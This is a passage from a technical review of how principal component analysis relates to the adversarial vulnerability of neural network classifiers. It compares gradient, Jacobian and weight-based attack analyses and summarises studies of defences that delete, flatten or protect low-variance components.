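For some networks, the weights alone are enough for a very effective universal attack. The best version of the method does use some data, because it starts from the average colour of ImageNet images. Starting from random noise instead lowered the success rate for GoogLeNet to 47.8%. Someone who has the weights may therefore not need the data to find the weakness. The data may still have a role in creating it, because the weights contain information from training.

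The theory behind IntriUAP gives an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a perturbation. If the nonlinear layers never increase distances, the bound is the product of the linear layers' largest singular values. The actual amplification may be far smaller, because one layer may map the direction it amplifies most to a direction that the next layer hardly amplifies.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show that a training choice can create sensitive directions without any change to the data. They trained a small network on MNIST with a penalty that concentrates a weight matrix's strength in a few singular values, which makes the network easier to compress. They held the sum of the squared singular values fixed, so replacing 100 equal singular values with 4 equal ones would make each five times as large.

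As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply and the perturbations aligned more closely with the top singular vectors. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues compared making the network more compressible with making all its weights larger. Both changes made it easier to attack with perturbations tailored to each image, but only compressibility made it more vulnerable to universal perturbations. PCA on the images couldn't have predicted either result.

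*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite in models that describe images in words. The study attacked three such models and compared their internal representations with the singular vectors of the next layer. In some layers, the attack shifted the representations towards the bottom singular vectors, which the next layer almost erases. On one model, deliberately pushing representations towards the bottom vectors did much more damage than pushing them towards the top ones.

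These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Barsbey and colleagues examine the perturbation, which does more damage if the network amplifies it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues examine the representation of the whole altered image, and the model loses information about the image if the next layer suppresses that representation. A network's vulnerable directions can therefore be at either end of a layer's spectrum, and neither end corresponds directly to high or low variance in the training images.

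### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here compares PCA on inputs with PCA on gradients at equal norm on the same models. Liu and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing their gradient-based subspace against an earlier attack that exploits low-dimensional structure in images. On an ImageNet network, the median perturbation was 1.40 with their method and 16.33 with the earlier one.

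That gap is weak evidence about PCA. The earlier attack separates each image into a simple background and a sparse foreground, and changes only the foreground. The two attacks also search differently. Without any subspace, Liu and colleagues' search method reached 2.05 on the same type of network, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in search methods.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. For one trained network, a researcher could take the top k components of the inputs and of the gradients, measure the average share of new gradients in each subspace, and compare fooling rates at equal norm with those of random subspaces. Until someone does this, we can compare the methods mainly by what they require and what they can find:

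| Analysis | Information used | Main cost | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on inputs | Inputs only | One decomposition, which takes seconds to minutes for small images | Where the data vary | Whether a model is sensitive there |
| PCA on gradients (Kamath and colleagues, Choi and Farnia) | The model and some inputs, often with labels | A gradient for each input and a decomposition | Sensitive directions that many inputs share | Weaknesses specific to one input |
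| Jacobian singular vectors (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | Hidden layers and about 64 inputs | Repeated Jacobian calculations and a search over layers | Input directions that a layer amplifies | Whether later layers turn the change into an error |
| Substitute gradients (Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | Other models, images and queries to the target | Thousands of gradients, then often thousands of queries | A subspace worth searching | The target's own gradient, without queries |
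| Weight analysis (Yan and Tian) | Some or all of the weights | A decomposition for each layer, then optimization | Directions that the layers amplify | Which inputs will change label |

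## Does removing or protecting principal components change a classifier's vulnerability?

If a classifier is vulnerable along the low components, deleting them from its inputs should make it more robust. Several research groups have tried this as a defence, and their results also test the low-component claim, as long as we can tell why a defence helped. A gain in robustness could have at least three causes:

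- The attacker has fewer dimensions to work with. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the hypothesis that adversarial examples are easier to make when inputs have more dimensions. In that case, projecting the inputs onto random directions should help as much as PCA does.
- The network's gradients have become smaller in every direction, including along the components that remain.
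- The deleted directions really were the vulnerable ones. In that case, the gradient should shrink mainly along those directions, and by more than chance predicts.

By deleting components, the defence may remove most of a perturbation if the attacker doesn't know about it. But an attacker who knows about the defence can keep the perturbation within the remaining components, as Carlini and Wagner did on MNIST.

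### Deleting components before training

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* reports tests with both kinds of attacker. The researchers projected the training set onto its first k principal components, trained a new classifier on the result, and projected every test input the same way. Attackers who didn't know about the defence computed their perturbations on the original classifier, while those who did included the projection in their calculations. The arrows show the change from the original classifier to the defended one.

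| Classifier and data | Components kept | Accuracy without attack | L2 norm of attack | Attacker knew? | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine, MNIST | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.5 | No | 99% → 2% |
| Linear support vector machine, MNIST | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.5 | Yes | 99% → 20% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.0 | Yes | 65% → 30% |
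| Linear support vector machine, smartphone motion data | 70 of 561 | 96.7% → 94.4% | 0.5 | Yes | 77% → 48% |

The defence helped even when the attacker knew about it, though it reduced accuracy slightly. Comparing the gains with chance can show whether it removed especially vulnerable directions. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, keeping 80 of 784 dimensions would cut the gradient's length to about 32%, so an attacker would need a perturbation 3.1 times as large. For the linear classifier on MNIST, the perturbation norm needed to fool it on half of the test images rose by a factor of 5.9, from 0.16 to 0.95. The deleted components therefore seem to have held more of the classifier's weights than expected by chance.

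The fully connected network gained much less. Keeping 40 dimensions would lengthen the step by a factor of 4.4 if the gradient were random, but the norm needed for a 90% success rate rose only from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.4. The deleted components may still have mattered to the original network, because the researchers trained a new network after the deletion, and it could have learned steeper slopes along the remaining components.

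They also varied the number of components kept for the linear classifier. The first 331 components of MNIST hold 99% of the variance, so keeping only those deletes exactly the low group. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and used an L2 norm of 1.0, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 57%. Keeping only 100 components reduced it to 6%, so most of the remaining gain came from deleting middle components. Even then, the classifier kept its largest weight, which was on the first principal component. The researchers explain that this component is closely aligned with the difference between the class means.

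A gentler version of the defence keeps every component but multiplies its coefficient by λᵢ^(c/2), where λᵢ is the component's variance and c is a positive number. This makes the low-variance components even smaller. A classifier can still use them, but only with very large weights, which regularization discourages. For the fully connected network with c = 2, an attacker who knew about the defence and took a single gradient step of norm 1.5 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 39% when the network received only 40 components and 72% without a defence. Accuracy on ordinary digits was 97.3%. Because this version keeps all 784 dimensions, having fewer dimensions can't be the only reason these defences work.

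However, PCA only marginally improved the robustness of a convolutional network for MNIST. The researchers suggest that the projection removes local information that convolutional layers use.

### Comparing PCA with random projections

Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, tested the role of dimension more directly. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with a linear first layer that reduced the image to the same number of dimensions, m. In some networks, the layer's weights were the top m principal components, computed without subtracting the mean image. In others, the weights were either random and fixed or learned during training.

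The attacker knew about the first layer and computed gradients through it. After normal training, the networks with PCA were more robust than both alternatives against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Robustness was highest with an intermediate number of components. Accuracy on ordinary images was lower with very few components, but this difference disappeared in networks with more hidden layers.

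Having fewer dimensions therefore can't explain the gain alone. But the comparison with random weights doesn't show that the low components were especially vulnerable, because PCA also keeps much more of the image. A random projection onto 103 of 784 dimensions keeps about 13% of an image's squared length on average, while the top 103 components keep 95%. The network with random weights has to amplify a weaker signal, which also amplifies the attacker's perturbation. A more informative control would be to delete equal-sized blocks of components from different parts of the ranking and compare the results.

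### Training on flattened images

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that changes only the training images. It is meant to reduce gradient leaking, in which a network's gradient points mostly away from the data manifold. Li, Cheng and colleagues approximated the manifold with the top principal components, projected the CIFAR-10 training images onto them, and trained a network on the projected images. At test time the network received ordinary images with no preprocessing, so no part of the defence was hidden from the attacker.

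They first measured where the gradients of normally trained networks lie. The table shows average shares of the gradients' squared length, alongside the shares expected by chance.

| Components | Share of variance | Chance level | DenseNet | Wide-ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–300 | 96.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 301–800 | 2.6% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801–3,072 | 0.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

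Li and colleagues emphasize that most of the gradient lies outside the first 800 components, but the same would be true of a random direction. Compared with a random direction, the gradient has a smaller share in the first 300 components and a larger share in the next 500. In the remaining components, its share is about the same as a random direction's for DenseNet and smaller for Wide-ResNet. The smallest perturbations that fooled the networks had almost the same distribution as the gradient. This agrees with Mouton's finding that networks are most sensitive somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

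On ImageNet, the first 6,351 components hold 99% of the variance but make up at most about 4% of the dimensions. In four normally trained networks, they contained between 33% and 63% of the squared gradient. Deleting all the other components without retraining would do little to protect these networks, because an attacker would need a step only 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

During training on CIFAR-10, the top components' share of the gradient was largest after the first pass through the data and then fell. This fits the theory that networks learn high-variance directions first and weaker ones later.

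Li and colleagues then trained DenseNet on flattened images. In some versions, they also added strong random noise along the ten components just below the cutoff, which made those components useless for classification. They compared the results with TRADES, a form of adversarial training:

| Training | Test error | Gradient share in first 300 | Gradient share in first 800 | Average gradient length | Average L2 norm of successful attack |
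| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5.9% | 4% | 27% | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| 800 components | 7.0% | 24% | 82% | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| 800 components and noise | 8.8% | 46% | 99% | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| 300 components | 11.7% | 71% | 97% | 0.075 | 0.256 |
| 300 components and noise | 16.5% | 94% | 99% | 0.060 | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 42% | 64% | 0.009 | 0.664 |

We estimate from the shares and lengths that flattening to 800 components reduced the part of the gradient outside those components from about 0.21 to 0.05, but the part inside them only from about 0.13 to 0.11. So the network mostly lost sensitivity along the deleted components, as we would expect if it had learned to use them during normal training. TRADES reduced both parts by about 95%. The comparison between training methods is only approximate because these are gradients of the loss, which also depend on how confident a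 network is.

The result also helps explain why low components are vulnerable. Flattening creates 2,272 directions in which the training images don't vary at all. If the vulnerability in those directions came mainly from the random initial weights, flattening should not have helped, and the theory of codimension suggests that it could even have hurt. Since flattening did help, the vulnerability along low components in these networks probably came mostly from training. The outcome might differ with other initial weights and regularization.

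Li and colleagues note that, of the two versions with 800 components, the one with added noise had a slightly longer average gradient, yet attacks on it needed larger perturbations. They argue that the gradient's direction must therefore matter as well as its length. But when the attacker can move anywhere, the first-order distance to the boundary depends only on the score and the gradient's length. The longer distance must come from something other than direction, such as larger scores or a curved boundary. The conflict also doesn't appear in Wide-ResNet, where adding noise made the gradients shorter.

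An average perturbation of only 0.308 fooled even the network with 94% of its gradient in the first 300 components, less than half of what it took to fool the network trained with TRADES. Training a network to ignore low-variance components therefore leaves much of its vulnerability in place.

Some of the apparent robustness also depended on a weak attack. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues combined flattening to 300 components with a different loss function. Under a 10-step L-infinity attack of size 8 (out of 255), accuracy was 43.9% with flattening and 25.6% without it. With 50 steps, accuracy fell to 29.2% with flattening and 9.2% without it. The increase from 10 to 50 steps reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 54.2% to 51.1%.

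### Components of a single input

*PCA as a defense against some adversaries* (Gupte, Banburski and Poggio, 2022) uses the row components of a single image, as Jere and colleagues did for detection. The defence removes these components one at a time, starting with the weakest, until the network's prediction changes, then returns the new prediction. Gupte and colleagues tested it on adversarial versions of 500 ImageNet photographs, made by attackers who didn't take the defence into account.

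For ResNet-18, the defence recovered the correct label for 100% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The figure was only 28% for images from a single gradient step with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, and 1.6% when the limit was 0.5. For two other attacks, it ranged from 38% to 56%.

The difference is probably due more to the attacks than to the components. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, so the image ends up just past the decision boundary and the correct class is usually the network's second choice. Returning the second choice recovered the correct label for 96.4% of those images. Almost any small disturbance might push such an image back across the boundary, but the study doesn't compare PCA with random noise. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about the defence could bypass it.

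Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, instead remove the top component. They work with language models, which represent each piece of a sentence as a vector. For each sentence, their method finds the top component of these vectors in the final layer and subtracts it. They report better robustness on eight datasets with similar accuracy on ordinary text, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed more than one component. The model applies this step during both training and use, so an attack on the finished model has to work despite it.

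These components describe a trained model's representation of one sentence, not directions in which the training inputs vary, so the result doesn't support the top-component claim.

### Why PCA can help one network and harm another

Two results from 2025 seem to conflict. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, replaced ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels (about 5% of them on MNIST). They kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small network on the projected data in the normal way. On MNIST, a single gradient step with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, but it stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a norm of 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA.

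The attacker had full access to the network, including its first layer. Sparse PCA also did better on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of planes and frogs, but its advantage was small against an attacker who could only query the network. The two methods differed little under L2 attacks on MNIST until the perturbations became larger.

Smaller gradients are the most likely explanation, because the effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a component of length 1, that sum is 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels and 6.2 if it is spread evenly over 39. The L2 length is the same in both cases, which fits the smaller advantage against L2 attacks. However, a network combines many components, so its full gradient need not be sparse, and Steunou and colleagues prove their exact guarantees only for linear classifiers. Both versions of PCA discard most directions,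 so comparing them doesn't show whether discarding low components helps. Steunou and colleagues also don't compare either version with a network that receives the original pixels.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* instead tested ordinary PCA with adversarial training. The researchers put the projection in the first layer of networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and widened the later layers to make up for the lost capacity. The attacker knew about the projection and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. PCA significantly reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on ordinary and attacked images.

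Both results can be true. Sparse PCA improved on ordinary PCA after normal training, but that doesn't imply that ordinary PCA improves an adversarially trained network. Normal training lets a network rely on fragile low components, so deleting them can help. Adversarial training already discourages the network from using them, so deletion may remove useful information without much benefit. The adversarially trained networks in the second study also had low accuracy even without PCA. The fully connected one was only 66.4% accurate on ordinary MNIST digits, compared with 97.7% after normal training.

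The size of the attack probably matters too. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4, almost the norm of a typical digit image. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can change the image a lot along the top components and doesn't need the low ones. PCA doesn't always conflict with adversarial training. Al-Najjar and Megyeri also combined the two, but with a limit of 0.1, and PCA improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks and left robustness to L-infinity attacks about the same.

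### Protecting components during training

Instead of deleting components, a developer can train a classifier against perturbations that are larger along some components than others. Tanner and colleagues studied which components are worth protecting in this way. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian and a linear rule with weights w* determines the labels, possibly with some noise. During training, the attacker can choose any perturbation d that satisfies

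Σᵢ dᵢ²/Δᵢ ≤ ε²,

where dᵢ is the perturbation along component i. A larger Δᵢ allows larger perturbations along that component and so protects it more. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation lowers the correct score by ε√(Σᵢ Δᵢwᵢ²). Training therefore discourages large weights along the protected components.

Tanner and colleagues derive equations for the trained classifier when both the number of inputs and the number of dimensions are very large. When there are also many more inputs than dimensions, their equations imply that the weight along component i is proportional to

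λᵢw*ᵢ / (λᵢ + pΔᵢ),

where λᵢ is the component's variance and p depends on the strength of the training attack. We can use this formula to compare three ways of choosing Δᵢ. For a component with variance 1 and another with variance 0.01, setting p = 0.1 in each case leaves these fractions of the original weights:

| Protection | Weight kept, variance 1 | Weight kept, variance 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
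| Proportional to variance | 91% | 91% |
| Uniform | 91% | 9% |
| Inversely proportional to variance | 91% | 0.1% |

Protection proportional to variance shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Uniform protection works much like ridge regression and mainly reduces the weights along low-variance components. Protection inversely proportional to variance almost removes those weights, so it resembles deleting those components with a gradual cutoff.

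Tanner and colleagues report that the uniform and inverse versions were effective on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The final attack used the trained classifier's own weights, so the defence didn't rely on keeping them secret. They argue that uniform protection works because it already favours fragile features, since a step of the same length is much larger relative to the natural variation along a low-variance component than along a high-variance one.

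This supports a limited version of the low-component claim, because protecting low components can reduce the number of successful attacks. But in the model, stronger protection also caused more errors on ordinary inputs, so the total error under attack did not always fall. Tanner and colleagues also prove that adversarial training makes almost no difference once there is enough data, if all directions have the same variance and the same importance to the labels.

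How much accuracy a classifier loses when a component is protected depends on the labels as well as the component's variance. When the attacker concentrated on directions unrelated to the labelling rule, strong enough adversarial training eliminated the errors the attack added. When the attacker concentrated on directions that the rule used, protecting them reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, and there was a single best strength for the training attack. Developers therefore can't use PCA alone to identify which components can be protected with little loss of accuracy.
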